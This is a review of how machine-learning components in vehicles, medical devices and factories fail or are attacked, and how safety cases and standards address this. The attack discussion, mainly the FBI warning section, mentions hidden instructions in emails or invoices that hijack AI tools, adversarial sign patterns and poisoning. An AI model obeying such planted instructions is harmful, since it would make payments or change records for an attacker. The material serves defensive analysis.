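Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. During 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes, mostly at construction sites. The best evidence is the recall reports Waymo had to file with the regulator.

The first of these, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers incidents from the spring. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human.

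Waymo said its cars entered the construction zones because the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception error and the second is a planning error, which could occur even if the car had recognised every cone. Waymo did not break the incidents down by reason or identify a learned component as the source, and the form's field for the cause is blank.

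The remedy addressed both reasons. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. The company began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

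In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the later figures from Waymo's November filing:

| Dates in 2026 | Recorded entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 incidents | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars | Restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software |
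| 1 October to 6 November | 8 incidents | Updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November, San Francisco Bay Area | 3 cars | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the 6 November update was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

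In another incident on the day of the update, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards an opening and hesitated until the officers closed the gap.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the company's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from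 California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It also stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. Until then, it had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and by the end of the month the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for that problem on 6 November.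 It described both recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it expands into more complex driving.

### Fixing one rare situation at a time

The autumn incidents show that the June remedy was incomplete, but it may still have helped. To tell, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update, and what share they entered in each period.

Lane closures are hard to recognise partly because they can be marked in very different ways, such as with a sign at a ramp, a row of cones or a line of patrol cars. Under ISO 21448, these are different triggering conditions for the same hazardous behaviour, and training a model on one may do little to help it recognise the others. The planning error is also hard to fix. Engineers cannot simply give closures absolute priority, because a car that never crosses a line of cones might brake sharply in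 fast traffic or hit a stopped vehicle.

Checking a remedy for a rare situation also takes a long time. To show that they would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo's updated cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any, by the 3/p rule. The company began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the June software. It could have tested the update on recordings and in simulation before then, but engineers tend to build such tests from the kinds of closure they already know about.

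The entries came in clusters, with five incidents on one day in April, seven cars on one day in May and three on one day in November. One would expect this in a fleet whose cars all run the same software. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, a second may well do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake is a poor predictor of the next driver's behavior. Three cars at one closure are therefore statistically closer to one failure than to three, although the road crew still has to deal with all three cars.

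None of the entries in the table would count as a crash, so they do not affect Waymo's low crash rate. Incidents that end harmlessly are still worth investigating, because a fleet with an excellent crash record can have a recurring hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that allowed its cars to stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software update had worked, because cars had continued to pass stopped buses. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after the update, but the update had been in use for most of a year by then, so the count alone does not show that the cars were breaking the law more often.

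### Reports about a surgical navigation system

The cars in the Waymo entries clearly drove into the closed lanes, but in medicine it is often unclear whether the device failed. TruDi, a navigation system made by Acclarent, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent added machine learning to it in 2021.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of problems with TruDi in about three years before the change, one involving an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of those cases the system allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after surgeons damaged a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed.

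Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right about the limits of the reports. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. Hospitals and manufacturers may also have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA warns that such reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified.

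Even an accurate report may not identify the cause. A surgeon can damage an artery while the display is correct, and the display can be wrong for reasons unrelated to machine learning. For example, navigation systems match an instrument's position to a scan taken before the operation, so if the two are badly aligned, every position on the screen will be wrong.

The increase is still large enough to justify a proper investigation. Engineers could run the recorded data from each operation through the software with and without the machine-learning features and see whether the displayed position changes. This could show how the features might cause errors, but not how often they do.

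### A robot death without machine learning

Sometimes an investigation finds that no learned component was to blame. In November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one worked properly. Many news reports claimed that the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers, which would make the case a real example of the error in the National Academies' hypothetical factory.

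The police disagreed. An investigator told the Associated Press that the robot was a simple machine for putting boxes on pallets, not an advanced one that used AI, and that it had not confused a person with a box. Its sensors detected boxes, and security footage suggested that the man had walked up to it carrying one, which may have triggered the arm. The police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault.

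If they were right, better training data could not have prevented the death, because there was no model to train. The usual protection is to cut power to the arm before anyone comes within its reach, and a robot with a learned person detector needs that protection too.

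## Recorded attacks and surveys of practitioners

Crash records and accident investigations mostly concern failures that no attacker caused. Evidence of attacks outside research comes from incident databases, official warnings and surveys of people who build machine-learning systems. These sources describe many attacks on chatbots, content filters and face recognition, but very few on learned components in vehicles, medical devices, power grids or factories.

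### Incident databases

An updated version of Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compares nine collections of AI incidents as of July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,500. Both cover ethical problems and misuse of AI as well as attacks. Two much smaller collections focus on security. One has 32 incidents gathered by academic researchers. The other is ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has 31 case studies.

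For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. They found only six. Four took place on social media, where people taught a Twitter chatbot to post abuse, hijacked another with written instructions, and slipped altered posts past the filters of Facebook and TikTok. In the fifth, fraudsters fooled the face-recognition login of a Chinese tax system and made $77 million from false invoices. The sixth involved a malicious file in software that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, relies on. This looks more like ordinary software tampering than an attack on a model.

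None of the six incidents involved a vehicle, medical device, power grid or factory. Another 27 only partly met the conditions, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

A different *SoK*, by May, Krüger and Leich (2024), examined 240 safety and security incidents from four databases. Many of the incidents involved autonomous driving or industrial robots, but most of the security incidents concerned generative AI or face recognition.

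These databases miss many incidents. Most rely on news reports, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the news favours dramatic events over minor ones. They found 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database for the period from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. By comparison, the IIHS study of crash rates began with 977 mandatory reports from US companies, covering only three and a half of those years. If news reports miss most crashes, they probably miss an even larger share of attacks, which are harder to recognise.

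### Attacks on learned components

The ATLAS case studies contain few malicious attacks either. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris removed cases that lacked details or relied only on human effort, then added well-known papers that claimed to be realistic, ending up with eight cases. In one of the more realistic cases, outsiders worked out which pieces of text made a learned virus detector trust a file, added them to malicious files, and reported the weakness to the manufacturer. Other cases were academic exercises, or attacks whose goal a criminal could reach more easily by other means.

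People have interfered with driverless cars by much simpler means that require no knowledge of the software. NPR reported in August 2023 that activists in San Francisco were immobilising the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The activists exploited the cars' cautious response to an obstruction, so a more accurate detector would not necessarily have helped.

### Conventional intrusions

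An intruder can also break into a system with a learned component without attacking the model. Raff and colleagues describe a face-recognition service whose training data and code were open to anyone because of a badly configured web service. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) found in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* that many of the 32 incidents they collected happened because standard security and privacy practices were neglected.

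Such intrusions into physical systems are hard to count. Tuovinen and Halunen searched two general cybersecurity databases, including CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and found no easy way to pick out the entries that involved AI. If an intruder froze the camera image in the robot cell, the entry might mention a stolen password but not the person detector.

### The FBI's December 2026 warning

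Attackers can also use AI against systems that may contain no machine learning. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes such attacks. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. The FBI reports that attackers have used AI against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October 2026. One of their tools is ARTEX, a program built to probe networks for weaknesses automatically.

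The attackers use familiar methods: finding login pages, trying common passwords on many accounts, and using stolen credentials to reach more systems. AI lets them do this much faster and combine several small configuration errors to take control of a network. The notice describes the attacks up to the theft of data and does not report disruption of physical equipment.

One of the FBI's recommendations does concern attacks on learned components. The FBI warns that an email or invoice can contain hidden instructions for an AI tool that reads it, and advises organisations to require human approval before such a tool can make payments or change records. The recommendation describes a possible attack and does not report a particular case.

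Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not name the culprits or the US agencies they targeted. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure organisations.

The warning still matters for learned components. In the robot cell, stealing a password already took an attacker less time than learning to fool the detector. If AI speeds up the theft, the attacker has even less reason to attack the detector.

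### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Falsified measurements are much better documented in satellite navigation than in grids or hospitals. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. In spoofing, the transmitter sends counterfeit signals instead. Changing a signal's apparent arrival time by one microsecond changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. A spoofer can make all the signals consistent with one false position, much as false meter readings of the form Hc are consistent with a false state of the grid.

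Aviation has the largest counts. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The first figure counts events and the second counts flights, and one source of interference can affect many flights.

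Researchers can detect GPS spoofing at sea from public data because ships broadcast their positions. A spoofed ship may appear to jump or to move at an impossible speed. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked for such patterns in broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). They found 31 areas where GPS was persistently abnormal, with strong evidence of large-scale spoofing in at least 22. Spoofing that moved a ship's apparent position slowly and plausibly would be harder to detect this way.

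The study detected spoofing in the Red Sea months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there, off Jeddah, in May 2025. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) reports that the grounding and several collisions and fires have been linked to spoofing. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such cases. Spoofing in the area could plausibly have caused the grounding, but its presence does not show what the crew relied on or whether they could have noticed the error.

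Interference has also occurred far from the Red Sea. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident involving seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026. On 9 November, interference affected aviation in the Netherlands, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) identifies a Russian naval vessel as the likely source. Marine insurers are preparing for very large claims, according to RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026).

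Satellite spoofing does not depend on machine learning. A conventional autopilot will steer by a false position, as will an officer who trusts the chart display or a learned component that uses the position as input. Spoofing could also defeat some safeguards for learned components, such as a monitor that detects a hijacked car by comparing its satellite position with its planned route. A check against radar, wheel sensors or landmarks would be harder to defeat, because the spoofer does not control them.

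### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal attacks that companies never made public, what they fear and whether they are prepared. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, from 11 industries by Raff and colleagues' count. They most often named poisoning as the attack that would do them the most harm. Only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. This is probably the same survey, since 25 of Kumar's 28 organisations (89%) said they lacked the right tools.

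Franziska Boenisch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 72 practitioners. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. The paper also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks deals with evasion, and that even people who know the risks struggle to evaluate the security of their own models.

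For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on machine-learning systems, and some had encountered real ones. The practitioners' concerns included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias introduced into models. Those who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently, so the reported concerns partly reflect prior knowledge.

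In a larger study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners to test whether researchers' assumptions match how companies use AI. For the six most studied types of attack, they examined what an attacker could see or change in practice. Every type was possible in at least one company, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would seldom be available. Laboratory success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a typical company.

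The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With so few people and six comparisons, the survey adds only weak evidence.

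None of these surveys focused on people who build vehicles, medical devices, energy systems or factory equipment. A carmaker with a large safety department may be better prepared than the average company in these samples, or may face attackers with different aims.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers seldom use the methods that dominate research. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

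They also obtained data from a company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that criminals had used for decades. This is good evidence that simple methods work. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones, because the company shared only the pages its detector was unsure about, which would exclude any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

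A stronger argument is that attackers will choose the method that works with the fewest resources. The main resource may be their own time, which researchers rarely measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest attempts, 320, but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team needed 608 attempts and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also surround a model with other checks. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

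Raff and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hospitals, where an attacker with enough access to alter a scan so that it fools a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, an attacker could remove a road sign or cover it with a bag instead of altering it to fool a model.

They also ask when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose attacks always fool the ordinary model but fool the robust one only as often as ordinary inputs do. Rearranging their formula, the robust model is better if an attack does more than k times as much harm as an ordinary error, where

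k = z(1 − p) / [p(A − z)]

With A = 95%, z = 8.5 percentage points and one attack in 10,000 images, k is about 980. For a car that takes ten images a second, that is an attack every 17 minutes, which is far too often to be realistic. With one attack in a billion images, k rises to about 98 million. Even a very large ratio is possible, because most ordinary errors on single images do no harm, while an attacker can pick the moment when an error would kill someone. Drawing a conclusion from the formula requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

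The argument that these attacks take too much effort may also not hold for long. Once someone has published a pattern that works, the next attacker can print it without calculating anything. Someone who wants to injure people or embarrass a manufacturer may need to succeed only once, unlike spammers and fraudsters, who want money and can try thousands of times.

### How much the missing records show

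Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim. Later papers repeat it without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites them when stating that no gradient attack on network intrusion detectors has been confirmed.

Attacks may go unrecorded because few organisations could recognise them. A car behaves the same way whether it misses a stop sign because of a printed pattern or because of glare. Unless someone keeps the images and examines the sign, the company will probably log the attack as an ordinary perception error. Abraham and colleagues likewise treat a lack of recorded incidents as "absence of evidence" rather than proof that no harm has occurred.

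The strength of the reply depends on how likely an attack is to be noticed. If each attack independently has a 10% chance of reaching the public record, the formula behind the 3/p rule gives about a 5% chance that 28 attacks would all go unrecorded. If each has a 1% chance, the same is true of 298 attacks.

Attacks that kill or seriously injure someone are probably much more likely to be discovered. After the Tempe crash, investigators reconstructed what the car had detected at each moment, and a strange pattern on a sign would be an obvious thing to look for in a similar inquiry. The empty record is therefore fairly good evidence that attacks on learned components have not often caused serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, or about hospitals, where a wrong diagnosis may never lead to an investigation.

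Bieringer and colleagues expect more reports to come directly from companies as laws like the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. That should reduce reliance on news coverage, but companies can report only the attacks they have recognised.

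## Safety cases and certification: how the evidence is put together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For well-established technology, a manufacturer can usually demonstrate safety by following recognised standards. This is harder with machine learning, because developers build learned components using methods very different from those the standards recommend. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a UK engineering institution, concludes that engineers will therefore need alternative safety arguments.

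### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 people who enter the robot cell". Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a record of 299 entries without a miss. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the two. Here, the argument is the 3/p rule, which relies on the entries being independent and typical of normal use. If the tester used the same volunteer every time, the record would be accurate but would not support the claim.

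Engineers usually start with one top claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each. They often diagram the result in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the context in which the argument holds.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car:

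| Stage | What the team must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, and descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Detect a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they reflect the safety requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
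| 3. Data | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | German images with signs not used in the UK removed, and synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | A standard detection network, chosen from several candidates by weighing missed signs against false ones |
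| 5. Verification | Results of tests or proofs on data the developers did not use | Extra images of hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration test results, and arrangements for monitoring | Repeat tests on the car's own computer, which stores the parameters less precisely |

At the end of each stage, the team also writes the corresponding part of the argument. The stages form a loop, so if verification fails, the team can go back to collect more data or revise a requirement.

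Developers train the model on the first of the three datasets and use the second to choose between candidate models. The third is for verification, and people independent of the developers have to collect and manage it. It should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, whereas the training data should be balanced.

Monitoring after release can also reveal that the original hazard list was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis.

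Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and a system that recommends sepsis treatment. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to set precise metrics or justify the criteria for data. AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to components that learn from rewards.

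### Example: a hospital alarm

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for patients whose condition is getting worse. Every 15 minutes, a model reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level and latest blood tests from the electronic record. It estimates the risk that the patient will need intensive care or die within 24 hours, and alerts staff if the risk is high. With the simple points score the hospital currently uses, a doctor sees 70% of the patients who deteriorate in time. All the figures are hypothetical.

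The top claim is that this version of the alarm is acceptably safe to use on the hospital's adult wards in place of the score. The hospital defines this as a timely visit for at least 75% of deteriorating patients, without so many false alarms that other patients lose care. The claim breaks down as follows:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. The team knows how the alarm could harm patients | A hazard analysis with nurses, doctors and engineers | Hazards nobody thought of |
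| B. The model gives timely warning of at least 85% of deteriorations | A test on recent patients from the same wards | The mix of patients may change |
| C. Staff respond in time to at least 90% of correct alarms | A trial on the wards | **Weakest link:** staff may respond less well after the trial |
| D. Patients are still protected if the alarm fails | Drills in which nurses go back to the points score | Nurses may get out of practice |
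| E. The records are genuine and correct | Security tests and checks against the patient | Staff with legitimate access |
| F. Claims A to E remain true in service | Monitoring, and a rule for handling changes | Slow or subtle changes |

For claim B, catching 870 of 1,000 deteriorations would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the model catches at least 85%. The test should count only alarms raised before staff had started to act, because Epic's sepsis model lost most of its apparent accuracy when researchers applied that condition.

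If claims B and C are both barely true, 85% × 90% = 76.5% of deteriorating patients get a timely visit, which meets the goal. If staff respond in time to only 80% of correct alarms, the figure falls to 68%, which is worse than the old score. At that response rate, even a model that caught 90% of deteriorations would raise the figure to only 72%.

Staff may well respond less over time, because most alarms will be false. Suppose the hospital has 500 patients, of whom five deteriorate each day, and the model raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Staff would then get about four correct alarms and 25 false ones a day. A short trial, in which staff know researchers are watching, is weak evidence of how they will respond a year later.

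### Tampered records

Claim E needs its own branch, because someone could alter either the training records or the live readings. For the training records, the evidence would include their provenance, cryptographic hashes and a random sample that clinicians have rechecked. For the live readings, each monitor could sign its data together with the time and the patient's identity, and outside testers could try to alter the readings of simulated patients.

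Nobody knows how often such attacks will happen, so the claim should not depend on their frequency. A better claim is that an intruder with one stolen staff password cannot suppress an alarm without someone noticing. Testers can try to disprove this claim directly.

This branch also exposes a weakness in claim D. An intruder who makes a patient's pulse and oxygen level look normal in the record will mislead the model. If nurses calculate the points score from the same record, the score will also be wrong, and the backup will fail at the same time as the alarm. A bedside monitor with its own alarm would still work, and so would measuring the patient's pulse by hand.

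### When retraining reopens the argument

The hospital will want to retrain the model as its patients and treatments change. A new version has different parameters, so the old test results no longer support claim B. The hospital could adopt this rule:

- Any change to the parameters or the alarm threshold reopens claim B, and the new version must pass a test on new patients before it goes into use.
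- New training records reopen claim E, because someone may have altered them.
- A change of more than 10% in the number of alarms reopens claim C, because staff may respond differently.
- A new type of input, a new kind of ward or a new definition of deterioration reopens the whole argument, starting with the hazard analysis.

The team should compare the two versions patient by patient as well as overall. Both might catch 870 of the same 1,000 deteriorations, even if the new version misses 40 that the old one caught and catches 40 that the old one missed. If most of the newly missed patients have the same illness, the new version has created a hazard that can't be seen in the total.

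Retraining on patients whom the alarm has helped can also make the model worse. If staff respond to an alarm and the patient recovers, the record shows an alarm but no deterioration. A model trained on such records will tend to rate similar patients as low-risk. The team therefore needs to identify patients who had urgent treatment after an alarm, and clinicians may have to judge what would have happened without that treatment.

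The safety argument can also fail when the model has not been retrained, as when Covid-19 changed the patient population that Epic's sepsis model assessed. Lee and colleagues add that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it. The hospital's contract should therefore forbid the supplier to change the model without notice.

### Criticisms of safety cases

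People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias, and that analysts should look for ways a system is unsafe.

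Evidence can also be accurate but fail to support the claim, as an example in AMLAS shows. The safety requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of images, and the target for the model is a mean average precision of 0.90. A detector that found 92% of signs and never reported a false one would score about 0.92, so it would meet the target but fail the safety requirement. AMLAS requires the team to check that the target is strict enough, and a careful check would reject this target.

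A third problem is false precision about confidence. Suppose a team is 95% confident in each of five claims and treats them as independent. Its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If another team divides the same argument into 20 claims and is 95% confident in each, the same calculation gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The difference comes from how the teams divided the argument, not from the system. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence and found that each could produce implausible results.

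Researchers have nevertheless kept trying to quantify confidence in safety cases. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes calculating confidence in a safety case for automated parking from evidence about the model and its operation. Another approach is to count the doubts that a team has resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. If a team has resolved nine doubts out of ten, the remaining one could be trivial or could invalidate the safety case.

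### Assurance 2.0 and safety performance indicators

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to these problems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. Some defeaters contradict a claim. For example, drugs that slow the heart may stop a patient's pulse from rising, so the hospital alarm might miss patients who take them. Other defeaters, such as the discovery that staff had already recognised many of the patients in the test, undercut the evidence.

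The team has to answer each defeater, change the system, or record the defeater as a residual doubt that somebody must accept. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a further step, in which analysts write a counter-case against the original claim. In the hospital, people who did not build the alarm should write the counter-case, since the developers may share the same blind spots.

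Assurance 2.0 does not try to reduce confidence to a single number, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that it leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds for accepting a case. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every defeater and still disagree on whether to accept the case.

Another reply is to keep testing the claims after release. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim may be false. For claim C, the hospital could record the share of correct alarms that led to a timely visit each month and investigate if it fell below 85%. With about 128 correct alarms a month and a true rate of 90%, the share would fall below that limit by chance in about 3% of months. Indicators like this suit common events but are much less useful for tampering, because an undetected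 attack does not appear in the figures.

### What standards and authorities ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, calls for an argument that a vehicle's AI system meets its safety requirements, supported by evidence on data, testing and operation. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The US standard UL 4600 covers the whole automated vehicle and calls for a safety case, an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, but it does not set a maximum crash rate.

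*Equipment in general.* ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards for AI systems, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will include requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, the series also considers how security threats affect safety.

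*Aviation.* The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people. EASA asks for a defined operating domain, evidence about data and training, and explanations that users can understand. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on this work.

*Medical devices.* The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. The hospital's retraining rule could form the basis of such a plan, but using the alarm for an entirely different purpose would fall outside it.

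British nuclear site licences require a safety case whether or not a plant uses AI. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI that covers safety engineering, human factors and managing a model throughout its life.

For power grids, the advice on industrial AI from CISA and its partners is voluntary. North America's mandatory grid security standards require companies to control access to important computer systems and track changes to them, but do not specify how accurate a model must be.

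The EU's AI Act treats AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. Manufacturers will need evidence of risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and resistance to attacks, including poisoning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It also requires the European Commission to take them into account when writing aviation rules.

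The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to equipment such as the robot cell. According to the European Parliament, it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is less clear whether this covers a detector whose parameters engineers freeze before sale. For autonomous mobile machines, the EU also requires a function that alerts a remote supervisor to danger, and the machine must not be able to run when that function is off.

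These were the legal positions and dates as of December 2026:

| Document | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | No | First published 2020, third edition 2023 |
| TR 5469 | No | Published January 2024 |
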